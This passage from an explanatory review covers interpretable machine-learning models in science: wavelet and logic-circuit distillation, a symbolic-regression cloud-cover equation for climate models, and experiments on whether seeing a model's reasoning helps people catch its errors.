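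Adaptive wavelet distillation uses a trained neural network to design a much smaller model. On the two problems tested, one in cell biology and one in cosmology, the smaller model predicted better than the network.

### Describing signals with wavelets

Wavelets are short wave shapes used to describe a signal, such as a sound or an image, at several scales. Scientists compare a wavelet with each part of the signal, using a narrow version to detect sudden changes and wider versions to detect slower trends. Each comparison gives a number called a coefficient.

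The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, is one step up followed by one step down. Suppose a sensor gives the readings 4, 6, 10 and 0. At the narrow scale, each coefficient is half the difference between two neighbours: (4 − 6)/2 = −1 and (10 − 0)/2 = 5. Both pairs average 5, so the coefficient at the wider scale, half the difference between those averages, is 0. These three coefficients and the overall average are enough to recover all four readings. They also clearly show that the signal's main feature is a sudden drop at the end.

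Researchers usually pick a standard wavelet that mathematicians designed for general use. Ha and colleagues let the shape adapt to the data and to what a neural network has learned. A short list of numbers, called a filter, determines the shape. The method works like this:

1. Train a neural network to predict the outcome.
2. Start with a standard wavelet and convert every training signal into coefficients.
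3. Convert the coefficients back into signals and feed those to the network. Its predictions stay the same, but its gradients now give an attribution for each coefficient.
4. Adjust the filter to reduce the total of three losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total stops falling.
6. Use the coefficients in a simple model, fit it to the real outcomes, and put the network aside.

The total of the three losses is

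$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}W(x_i;\lambda)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert a_i\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, where *x*ᵢ is one of the *m* training signals and x̂ᵢ is the same signal after conversion into coefficients and back. Any difference between them means information has been lost.

The second term, the wavelet loss, keeps the shape a valid wavelet. For example, a valid wavelet must give zero for a flat signal. The wavelet loss also includes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by λ, which favours shapes that can describe a signal with few large coefficients.

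The third term, the interpretation loss, is the first to involve the network. It is γ times the sum of the absolute values of the attributions *a*ᵢ. Suppose two coefficients have attributions of 3 and 4, and a slightly different wavelet would change these to 5 and 0. With the usual scaling, switching between valid wavelets leaves the sum of the squares unchanged (25 in both cases), but the sum of the absolute values falls from 7 to 5. The loss therefore favours a wavelet for which the network's predictions depend on only a few coefficients.

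Ha and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They generated outcomes from a known wavelet, trained a network on them, and started the distillation from three different shapes. Each time, the result moved much closer to the known wavelet. However, they chose λ and γ by how close the result came to that wavelet, which is impossible with real data because the right answer is unknown. The test therefore shows that the method can recover the right shape, but not that a scientist would know which settings to use.

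### Predicting when a cell takes in its cargo

Cells take in many molecules by folding a patch of their outer membrane inwards. A protein called clathrin forms a coat around the growing pit. If the pit pinches off inside the cell, the cell takes the coat apart with the help of a second protein, auxilin. Auxilin arrives in a burst lasting several seconds, just as the coat starts to come apart, according to *Distinct Dynamics of Endocytic Clathrin-Coated Pits and Coated Plaques*. Biologists can attach fluorescent tags to both proteins and film them. A model that predicted the auxilin signal from the clathrin signal would let them recognise which pits had pinched off without tagging auxilin.

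The data consisted of 2,936 traces for training and 1,005 for testing. Each trace was a series of 40 numbers showing the clathrin's brightness over time, and the outcome to predict was the auxilin's average brightness. The neural network was an LSTM, a type designed for sequences. Ha, Singh and Yu (2021) mention in *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* that it had taken years to build.

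The small model takes the six largest coefficients at each of five scales, multiplies each of these 30 numbers by a weight, and adds up the results. Because it uses only the largest coefficients, the timing of the event within the trace doesn't affect the prediction. Its R² was 0.262, about 10% higher than the network's 0.237. Each prediction took 0.0002 seconds, compared with 0.0449 seconds for the network.

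Both models leave about three-quarters of the variation in auxilin unexplained. One reason may be that auxilin is an imperfect marker, since small and variable amounts of it are present throughout the life of an ordinary pit. The small model's lead is also less certain than it looks, because an R² of about 0.25 measured on 1,005 traces has a standard error of about 0.02 by a standard approximation, nearly as large as the gap. Testing both models on the same traces makes the comparison more precise than that error implies, but Ha and colleagues report only the variation across five random seeds (about 0.001).

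People can check the small model by looking at its wavelet, which responds most strongly to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop. Biologists already knew that the clathrin coat grows around the pit and that the cell quickly dismantles it after the pit pinches off, so the specialists working with Ha and colleagues could see that the model was using a plausible signal and not, for example, a slow drift in the microscope's brightness.

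This check is useful but limited. Different values of λ and γ produced very different wavelets, although most of them detected sudden changes. The sharp drop is therefore better supported than the wavelet's exact shape, which the team chose because it gave the best predictions. The team also did not run a new experiment on cells, such as slowing the removal of the coat, to test their interpretation of the wavelet.

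### Estimating how much matter the universe contains

Matter bends light, so the matter between Earth and a distant galaxy slightly distorts the galaxy's image. Astronomers use these distortions to map matter, including dark matter, which they can't observe directly. The maps help them estimate Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy in the form of matter (about 0.3).

Ha and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 simulated maps from universes with ten different settings, and it reached an R² of 0.92 on test maps. They distilled it into a filter for finding peaks, which are places where matter is concentrated. The small model slides the filter over a map, counts the peaks of each strength, and picks the simulated universe with the most similar counts. Its typical error in Ωₘ was 0.01029, compared with 0.01156 for the network. From those errors, I calculate that the small model's R² would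 be about 0.94.

The filter was symmetrical and resembled the "matched filters" that cosmologists had already used to find peaks. The counting method was also older. It came from *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, in which Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018) examined the first layer of a network trained on maps from 96 simulated universes. One of its filters was almost the same as the standard Laplace filter, which subtracts the average of the neighbouring pixels from the central one. A peak of 10 scores 4 if the surrounding values are 6, but only 1 if they are 9. The network was apparently using the steepness of peaks, whereas cosmologists had been counting them by height.

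Ribli and colleagues therefore discarded the network and counted peaks by steepness. With the best filter, the error in Ωₘ was 0.0043, compared with 0.0055 for the network and 0.0112 for counting by height. Examining the network had led them to a more accurate method, based on an idea they could explain in one sentence.

### Why the small models won

Ha and colleagues also tested a standard wavelet, and one that adapted to the data without the interpretation loss.

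| Model | R² in cell biology (higher is better) | Error in Ωₘ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wavelet | 0.197 | 0.01569 |
| Adaptive wavelet without the network's help | 0.231 | 0.01354 |
| Neural network | 0.237 | 0.01156 |
| Adaptive wavelet distilled from the network | 0.262 | 0.01029 |

In both cases, the adaptive wavelet did better than the network when it was trained with the network's attributions and worse when it was trained without them. A scientist who had refused to train a black box would have ended up with a less accurate interpretable model.

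Ha and colleagues' small models can outperform the neural network they were distilled from. They take only the shape of the wavelet from the network and learn the rest from real outcomes, so they can be right in cases where the network is wrong. By contrast, *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines distillation as finding a simple model that gives the same answers as a complicated one in as many cases as possible. Under that definition, every disagreement with the complicated model is an error.

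The small models also had useful knowledge built in. The cell model ignores timing, while the LSTM had to learn to ignore it from fewer than 3,000 traces. In cosmology, Ribli and colleagues suggest that counting works better because a network can't explicitly build a histogram. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them, for example by giving the LSTM many more traces.

The cosmology comparison may also have favoured the small model. It chooses among ten known values of Ωₘ, so its error is zero whenever it picks the right one, while a network that can output any number is nearly always slightly off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same counting method did worse than the network when it used standard filters. Testing both on universes with values between the ten would show how much this difference mattered.

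Imitating a network can take surprisingly little data. Boix-Adserà proves that where a simple model can match the original as closely as anyone likes, the number of examples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of cases in which the two models may disagree and δ is the chance that the distillation fails. For 1% disagreement and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 300. Learning from scratch usually takes far more, because the learner doesn't have the finished network to consult. But the result covers only networks that a simple model can match. Boix-Adserà does not expect this of arbitrary networks, and when no simple model matches exactly, there are cases where no finite number of examples is enough to find the best one.

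Cosmologists can now replace the network with fixed wavelets for some of these tasks. Tersenov, Starck and Kilbinger (2026), in *The joint wavelet $\ell_1$-norm matches neural compression for tomographic weak-lensing inference*, compared a neural network with a fixed wavelet on simulated maps that included realistic noise. They grouped the wavelet coefficients by strength and summed their absolute values in each group. They did this for pairs of maps together to capture how matter at different distances is related. This summary constrained three properties of the universe as tightly as the network did, within the uncertainties. It needs no training and scientists can inspect it, but the analysis still uses a neural network to turn the summary into estimates. *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026) describes another family of fixed wavelet measures that performs about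 as well as neural networks and has already been applied to real observations.

### What simulated maps can hide

Real maps are much noisier than the ones on which Ribli and colleagues discovered their filters. When they added noise and blurring to imitate planned surveys, they had to switch to a more robust filter, and the error in Ωₘ was 0.0148. When they imitated surveys running at the time, the error was 0.0303. Counting peaks by steepness was still more accurate than counting them by height, but by a smaller factor.

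A model can also learn features of the simulation itself, just as the chest X-ray networks learned features of the hospital. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* recounts a 2022 project that trained a model on about a million simulated galaxies. The model could estimate a universe's matter density to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But models trained on either of two sets of simulations failed on the other, and because the models were opaque, researchers couldn't easily tell what they had learned. Ha and colleagues' filter makes this kind of failure less likely because real peaks are known to carry information about matter. Two simulations could still produce peaks of slightly different steepness, and only a test on the second simulation would reveal the difference.

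The filter's match with expectations could hide something new. Ha and colleagues take its resemblance to known filters as reassurance, but their procedure made some resemblance likely. They trimmed the filter from 12 × 12 pixels to the central 3 × 3 and used it only to count peaks. If the network had also learned something from the empty regions between peaks, the small model would have lost it. One way to check is to test whether the network's predictions help explain the small model's errors. If they do, the network has learned something that the filter leaves out.

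Neither model could reveal an effect that the simulations lack. For that, scientists need real observations and a way to notice that the simulations don't fit them. Ribli and colleagues point out that peak counting, the simpler method, has an advantage here. A network will produce a value for Ωₘ even from a map of a sky unlike anything it was trained on. Someone who counts peaks can compare the real counts with the simulated ones, and if no simulated universe comes close, the mismatch is either a discovery or a sign of a mistake.

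### When scientists can accept a black box

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that researchers can often trust an opaque method without examining how it works. Its main example is the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. The telescopes collect data faster than people can analyse it. The 2019 image used data from 2017, and an image published in 2024 used data from 2018. The existing network observes for about a week each year, and a planned expansion would raise that to about three months, adding to a backlog that machine learning could clear.

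The paper sets conditions for trusting such a method. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of any bias that the method's design introduces. They should first test it on objects that other methods have already explored. If they use it on other objects, its results must also agree with those from independent methods.

In a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a neural network trained on their work found 2,487 more candidates. Scientists looked at these and confirmed 1,701. They didn't need to know how the network worked, because they could check each candidate by looking at the image.

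Simulations can be a worse source of opacity than machine learning. No simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfies all eleven tests derived from observations, and astronomers can't tell which assumption is at fault. PRIMO, a program that learned from 30,720 simulated images, produced a picture of another black hole that was twice as sharp as the original. Its algorithm is fairly transparent, but the paper advises against trusting details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because they come from the simulations. Similarly, people can read the filter in the wavelet model of Ωₘ, but ten simulated universes are a narrow training set, so the model would need the same outside tests as a black-box model.

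These conditions are sensible where scientists want reliable answers, and mistakes in astronomy rarely hurt anyone. They are less helpful where scientists want understanding. A biologist could use an accurate black box to predict which pits succeed, but not to learn what a successful one looks like. The paper cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that understanding depends less on seeing inside a model than on having evidence that links it to the phenomenon. The build-up and sharp drop are informative partly because biologists already had that evidence, but without a readable model they would not have known which evidence to compare the model with.

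### Distillation for speed

The standard wavelet was as fast as the distilled one in the cell experiment, so the speed came from the model's small size and simplicity. Engineers can also shrink a black box, for instance by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely, but it remains a black box. Distillation speeds up predictions but not development, because someone still has to train the large network first.

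In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) pursue both aims by distilling neural networks into circuits of logic gates. Each gate takes two true-or-false inputs, such as whether a blood value exceeds a threshold, and combines them with an operation such as AND or OR. The last layer counts the results in favour of each answer. The circuit learns from both the true labels and the neural network's probabilities. A probability of 70% for a patient labelled ill adds the information that the case is not clear-cut.

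On a hepatitis C dataset, the neural network uses about 9 million basic gate operations per prediction, while one of the distilled circuits uses about 2,300. The circuit's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 93.6%, compared with 98.1% for the network.

Results on the other datasets suggest that distilled models rarely beat their networks, as Ha and colleagues' models did. Suh and Jha tried four versions of their method on 20 datasets. The best version was less accurate than the neural network on 16 of them, by 27 percentage points on one. Distillation didn't reliably improve the circuits. The version that tuned all its settings together beat an ordinary logic circuit on ten datasets and did worse on eight.

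Suh and Jha trace one prediction through the hepatitis C circuit to show that people can follow it. Eight results favoured disease and seven favoured health, so the circuit classified the patient as ill. The reasons were that one liver enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, was above 40.62 units per litre and two others were below certain levels. The low levels are odd because doctors normally regard high levels of those two enzymes as a sign of liver damage. The pattern may be real in these data or may reflect how the patients were selected. A doctor who read the circuit could question the pattern before anyone used the model.

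## An equation for cloud cover in climate models

Ha and colleagues, and Suh and Jha, trained a neural network and then distilled it into something smaller. Climate scientists have also used a computer to search the data directly for a short formula. The formula described here estimates how much of the sky is cloudy, and it has to work in a climate that nobody has observed yet.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates, in small time steps, how air, heat and water move between cells. For runs that cover decades, the cells are typically 50 to 100 km wide, because smaller ones would take too much computing time. Many clouds are far smaller than a cell. Two cells with the same average humidity can have very different amounts of cloud, and the difference matters because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. The model therefore needs a rule, called a parameterization,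 that estimates the cloudy share of each cell from its average conditions.

The climate model ICON used a rule from 1989 that calculates cloud cover almost entirely from relative humidity, the water vapour in the air as a share of the most the air can hold at that temperature. Below a threshold humidity the rule gives no cloud, and above it cloud cover rises with humidity.

### Why a neural network can fail in a climate model

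A neural network can fit cloud data much better than such a rule, but the climate model uses each prediction to calculate the next state of the air, which becomes the network's next input. Small errors can build up until the inputs no longer resemble the training data. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) used a neural network in place of ICON's formulas for how droplets and ice form, grow and fall, and recorded how long the simulation ran before it became unstable.

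| Training samples | R² in a stand-alone test | Stable for |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 10 million | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 0.74 | At least 10 years |

A network that failed within a week and one that lasted a decade differed by only 0.07 in R², so the usual test is a poor predictor of such failures.

A warmer climate also has conditions that are missing from today's data. In 2018, Rasp and colleagues found that a network trained on the present climate performed well when they made the sea surface 2°C warmer, but made large errors at 4°C (described by Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*). *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026), a paper on ocean models, still calls prediction in unseen conditions a significant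 challenge.

### Searching for a formula

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues looked for a rule nearly as accurate as a network but short enough to read. Their data came from a simulation with cells about 2.5 km wide, fine enough to show individual storms. It covered 40 days from August 2016 and 40 from January 2020. They averaged the results over 80 km cells, so for each large cell they had the averages a climate model would supply and the cloud cover the rule should predict.

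Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula that someone has already written down. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well:

1. Choose the building blocks: the features, constants, and operations such as addition, division and logarithms.
2. Generate a set of random formulas.
3. Score each formula on its error and its complexity. In this study, cubing a number counted as much as two multiplications, and an unusual function such as the arcsine counted as much as nine.
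4. Keep the best formulas, and make new ones by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, and list the best formulas found at different levels of complexity.

Unlike the search that produced the seizure score, this one can't prove that no better formula exists. The team ran it for about eight hours at a time and collected roughly 600 formulas.

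The software could use only five or six of the 24 candidate features, which included wind speed, pressure and height. To choose them, the team trained a neural network on each feature alone and kept the best feature, then tried each of the others as a second, and so on. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and the rate at which relative humidity changes with height. Choosing one at a time can miss features that are useful only in combination, and a more thorough search took so much computation that the team could confirm only the first two choices.

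They also wrote down what a physicist would expect of any such formula:

- Cloud cover lies between 0 and 100%.
- Air without cloud water or ice has no cloud.
- Cloud cover does not fall when relative humidity, cloud water or cloud ice rises and everything else stays the same (three separate constraints).
- Cloud cover does not rise when temperature rises.
- The formula has no sudden jumps.

Before relying on these constraints, the team checked them against the simulation by grouping similar samples and measuring the slope in each group. The humidity constraint held in every group. Those for cloud water, cloud ice and temperature held in only about three-quarters of the groups on average, so the team required the final formula to satisfy them only in most cases.

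### The equation term by term

The chosen formula adds three terms:

$$f = I_1 + I_2 + I_3$$

$$I_1 = 0.4435 + 1.159\,h - 0.0145\,t + 2.03\,h^2 + 0.00066\,t^2 h$$

$$I_2 = 0.2\,(g+3)\,g^2 \qquad\qquad I_3 = \frac{-1}{q_c/1.157 + q_i/0.307 + 1.06}$$

Here *h* is relative humidity minus its average of 0.6025, and *t* is temperature minus its average of 257 K (−16°C). *g* is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and *q*c and *q*i are the milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. The formula has 10 adjustable numbers in this form, or 11 when the features are standardised.

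The first term gives 44% cloud cover in average air, and generally more in humid air and less in warm air. Its last part strengthens the effect of humidity where the temperature is far from average, for instance near the ground in the tropics.

The second term mostly detects stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that form over cool seas beneath a layer of warm, dry air. Relative humidity drops sharply at the top of these sheets. The term peaks at 0.8 when humidity falls by 20 percentage points per 100 metres.

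The third term lowers the predicted cloud cover where there is little water or ice to form cloud. It is −0.94 in air with neither, −0.10 with 10 mg of cloud water, and −0.03 with 10 mg of cloud ice. Ice shrinks the term more than water does, partly because high clouds tend to spread out.

One example is air over a cool sea at 7°C with 80% relative humidity and 10 mg of cloud water, where humidity falls by 10 percentage points per 100 metres. The equation's three terms are then 0.49, 0.40 and −0.10, so it predicts 78% cloud cover. Without the drop in humidity, it would predict 38%.

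The sum can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a final step limits cloud cover to that range. This step also sets cloud cover to zero if there is no cloud water or ice.

### How a physicist can check it

To test the humidity constraint, one calculates the slope of the formula with respect to relative humidity:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \text{RH}} = 1.159 + 4.06\,h + 0.00066\,t^2$$

At the average temperature, the slope is zero when *h* is −0.286, a relative humidity of about 32%. In drier air the slope is negative, so the formula gives more cloud as the air dries out, which makes no physical sense. The first term rises from 0.28 at 32% humidity to 0.37 at 10%.

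Grundner and colleagues fixed this by using the humidity at the turning point whenever the real humidity is lower. The change affects about 1% of samples and did not make the formula less accurate. Their network with all 24 features broke the same constraint above 95% humidity, and they thought a similar fix would be difficult.

The same kind of calculation for temperature gives a slope of −0.0145 + 0.0013*th*, which becomes positive in air that is both warm and humid. At 95% humidity, the slope is positive above about 16°C, so the formula predicts more cloud as the air warms. This may not be a mistake, since the simulation didn't always satisfy the temperature constraint. But anyone who wants to use the formula in a warmer climate can see in advance where it might be wrong.

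### Accuracy, and transfer to observation-based data

The equation's R² was 0.94 on parts of the simulation that the team had held back. Neural networks reached 0.933 with three features, 0.944 with four and 0.962 with the same five features as the equation. The team calls the equation's performance comparable to the networks', but the equation left about 6% of the variation unexplained, while the five-feature network left less than 4%. The network with all 24 features had a typical error of 5.5 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with 10.2 for the equation. The equation was weakest at reproducing the distribution of thin, high clouds.

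The team then tried the models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. None worked without adjustment (R² was below 0.15), partly because ERA5 has different amounts of cloud water and ice. So the team refitted each model to a small sample of ERA5 and tested it on the full dataset.

With a single column of air at a single moment, the equation had a typical error of 12.1 points, compared with 14.1 for the best networks. With 32 time steps, the five- and six-feature networks overtook it, and with plenty of data the ranking was the same as on the original simulation. The equation's advantage therefore held only with extremely little data, and it probably came from having few numbers to adjust rather than from being readable. Even then the advantage was not reliable, because a slightly shorter equation from the same search had an error of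 14.7 points.

### Running the equation in a climate model

None of these tests involved a running climate model. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* (2025), Grundner and colleagues put the equation into ICON's atmosphere. At first this upset the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation, so they adjusted 24 numbers, including the equation's ten. They did this with an automatic search that began with two-day simulations and progressed to year-long ones. They tuned the original model in the same way, then simulated 20 years with each model and compared the results with observation-based data.

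| Typical error | Original rule | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Total cloud cover (percentage points) | 11.66 | 9.87 |
| Outgoing heat radiation (W/m²) | 8.62 | 8.34 |
| Reflected sunlight (W/m²) | 11.41 | 11.30 |

The error in cloud cover fell by 15% worldwide, by 76% over the Southern Ocean, and by 24% to 54% off five subtropical coasts where stratocumulus is common. Radiation improved only slightly, and the excess of cloud over Canada and Greenland grew.

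To separate the equation's effect from that of the tuning, the team put each rule into the model they had tuned for the other and readjusted only the rule's own parameters. In the original model's settings, the equation's error in cloud cover was 9.71 points, so the improvement in cloud cover came from the equation. The evidence on sunlight is weaker, because in those settings the equation did worse than the original rule (12.22 against 11.41). The average improvement the team reports is due to the original rule doing very badly in the equation's settings (14.64).

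The equation added no computing time, whereas Sarauer and colleagues' network tripled ICON's running time, from 1.5 to 4.5 hours per simulated year, because it was 155 times slower than the formulas it replaced. They hadn't optimised it, though, and they cite another group whose network ran 18 times faster than the formulas it imitated.

Because the formula is readable, readers can see what the tuning changed. It cut the starting value in the first term from 0.44 to 0.12, a large change for a formula that had fitted the detailed simulation well. It also raised the temperature at which warming starts to add cloud, at 95% humidity, from 16°C to about 33°C, and air that hot and humid is very rare.

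Grundner and colleagues credit the first term with the improvement over the Southern Ocean and the second with the improvement off the subtropical coasts, where it is most active. This explanation fits the physics, but they did not run the model without the second term. When they had earlier removed that term and refitted the rest to ERA5, the equation lost no accuracy, so the term's value in ICON deserves a direct test. A 2026 project report from DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, nevertheless includes the equation among the components of a new version of ICON that uses machine learning.

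### Warmer climates, and where networks do better

Grundner and colleagues also ran the new model with the sea surface 4°C warmer. It remained stable and gave plausible results, such as higher cloud tops and fewer low clouds away from the poles. But total cloud cover fell by 1.65%, whereas it rose by 1.5% in a manually tuned version of the original model. The changes in cloud amplified warming in the new model, adding 0.53 W/m² of heating per degree, but dampened it in the original, removing 0.28 W/m² per degree. The loss of low cloud matches many other climate models, but reading the formula can't show which version is right, and there are no observations of such a climate to test them against.

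Some of the equation's stability in warmer conditions may come from its inputs, which include relative humidity. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so the amount of vapour will exceed anything in today's data, while relative humidity will stay in much the same range. A neural network can also use relative humidity, and *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) tests this approach. *CERA* (2025) trains a network to find such stable quantities, which requires example inputs from a warmer climate but not the correct outputs.

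Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that an opaque model can work in a warmer climate. They trained a network for clouds and convection (the rising of warm, moist air) on present-day data only, and it ran stably for ten years with the sea surface 4°C warmer. It matched a more detailed simulation as closely in those conditions as in the present climate. The network's inputs included the state of the air at the two previous time steps, and the simulation became unstable without them. In total, the network used 32 vertical profiles of 30 values each, far more inputs than symbolic regression can handle.

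Networks have also improved the simulation of today's weather and climate. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that a network for storm clouds ran stably for over a decade and made the amount and timing of rain much more realistic. In *The application of a neural network-based scale-adaptive cloud-fraction scheme*, Chen (2025) used a network for cloud cover in a weather model. The network reduced a long-standing cold bias over the Tibetan Plateau and made the simulated track of a tropical cyclone more accurate. Opaque models are easier to accept in weather forecasting because forecasts can be checked against the real weather within days.

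In *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise the recent history of the air in a few numbers, then replaced that part of the network with simple, readable equations for how the numbers change over time. The equations kept most of the accuracy gained from including this history, but for rainfall the team has tested them only outside a running climate model.

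### What constraints do for a network

A developer can impose several of the same constraints on a model without a readable formula. Any model's output can be limited to between 0 and 100%, and Grundner and colleagues did this for their networks too. The networks learned by themselves that air without water or ice has no cloud.

In tests by Sarauer and colleagues, such limits kept simulations running longer but did not make the simulated climate more accurate. The simulations crashed within days without a rule against negative amounts of water and ran for several years with it. Adding a second rule, which kept the rates of change within the range seen in training, let them run for the full ten years. The rules typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at each step. The network overestimated cloud cover by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the original formulas. All its training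 data came from 12 days in January, and the model was harder to tune for July.

A slightly wrong constraint can also do harm. When Sarauer and colleagues forced the network to conserve water within each cell, clouds appeared at the wrong heights, because the original formulas conserve water over a whole column, which can lose water as rain. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) warns that physical constraints don't guarantee good predictions in new conditions and can make a model less stable.

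When no constraint covers an error in a network, developers need further tests or post-hoc explanations to find it, and such explanations can work. *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) describes a network that had the best stand-alone accuracy but performed poorly inside ICON. SHAP-style attributions showed that it relied on non-causal links with rain and snow. The fix was to use a different network without those links, which ran more stably, whereas Grundner and colleagues repaired their equation by changing how it treats one feature.

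## Experiments on whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors

Grundner and colleagues found the fault in their cloud equation by calculating its slope, and the doctors in Pittsburgh questioned the asthma rule when they saw it. Such cases suggest that people who can see how a model reaches its answers will notice when it is wrong, but they are a biased sample because people rarely hear about faults that a reader overlooked. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many people miss them.

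### Guessing apartment prices with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2018; published in 2021) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which had an R² of 0.82.

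The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of the model, or no model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and it was either clear, with its weights on the screen, or a black box. The researchers chose the weights and apartments so that all four versions gave the same rounded predictions in nearly every case. Any difference between these four groups therefore came from how the model looked.

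After practising on ten apartments, each person with a model went through three steps for each of twelve new ones:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See the model's prediction.
3. Estimate the real price.

Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $900,000, the model predicts $1.1 million, and the person then estimates $1 million. The person's guess about the model was off by $200,000, and their own estimate deviated from its prediction by $100,000.

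The last two apartments were included to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the invented apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who noticed the odd layout had good reason to estimate a price well below the model's prediction.

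People shown the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its output, so it was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, even though on average people would have done better to copy the model's predictions unchanged.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights gave estimates further from the real price than people with a black box did, and people without any model did best. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes, and found similar results. In both experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model were the least accurate on ordinary apartments,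 both at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices.

### Why the visible weights might have got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since someone busy with weights and sums may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People made their final estimate while their own guess of the model's output was still on the screen. Those with a clear model had correctly guessed that the output would be high, while those with a black box had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would account for the unusual layout.

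In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box's advice as a human expert's also made no significant difference. This time, people with a clear model corrected the errors about as well as everyone else, possibly because making their own estimates first made them look at each apartment.

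The fourth experiment tested the overload account more directly. The researchers dropped the guessing step, which removed one possible anchor, and gave 800 people a two-feature model, either clear or opaque. For the strange apartments, half of them also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected it less. With the message, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

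This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it, because the clear model in that experiment had only two weights to take in. Perhaps people also treat a visible calculation as a justification, since seeing that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 gives them a reason for the high price. The message would counteract that too, because it practically tells people to distrust the prediction. Under either explanation, it makes sense for software to warn users about unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect them. They also suggest asking users for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until someone wants to see them.

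The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50, and the experiments included only a few unusual apartments. A doctor who sees a negative weight on asthma can check it against medical knowledge, and so may be better at catching errors.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Regulators had recently called for explanations as a safeguard against models' errors, but there was little evidence that they worked. US rules on medical software also rely on doctors being able to review its advice.

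The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes this explanation as a heat map of the X-ray areas behind the diagnosis.

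Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The model changed this as follows:

| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

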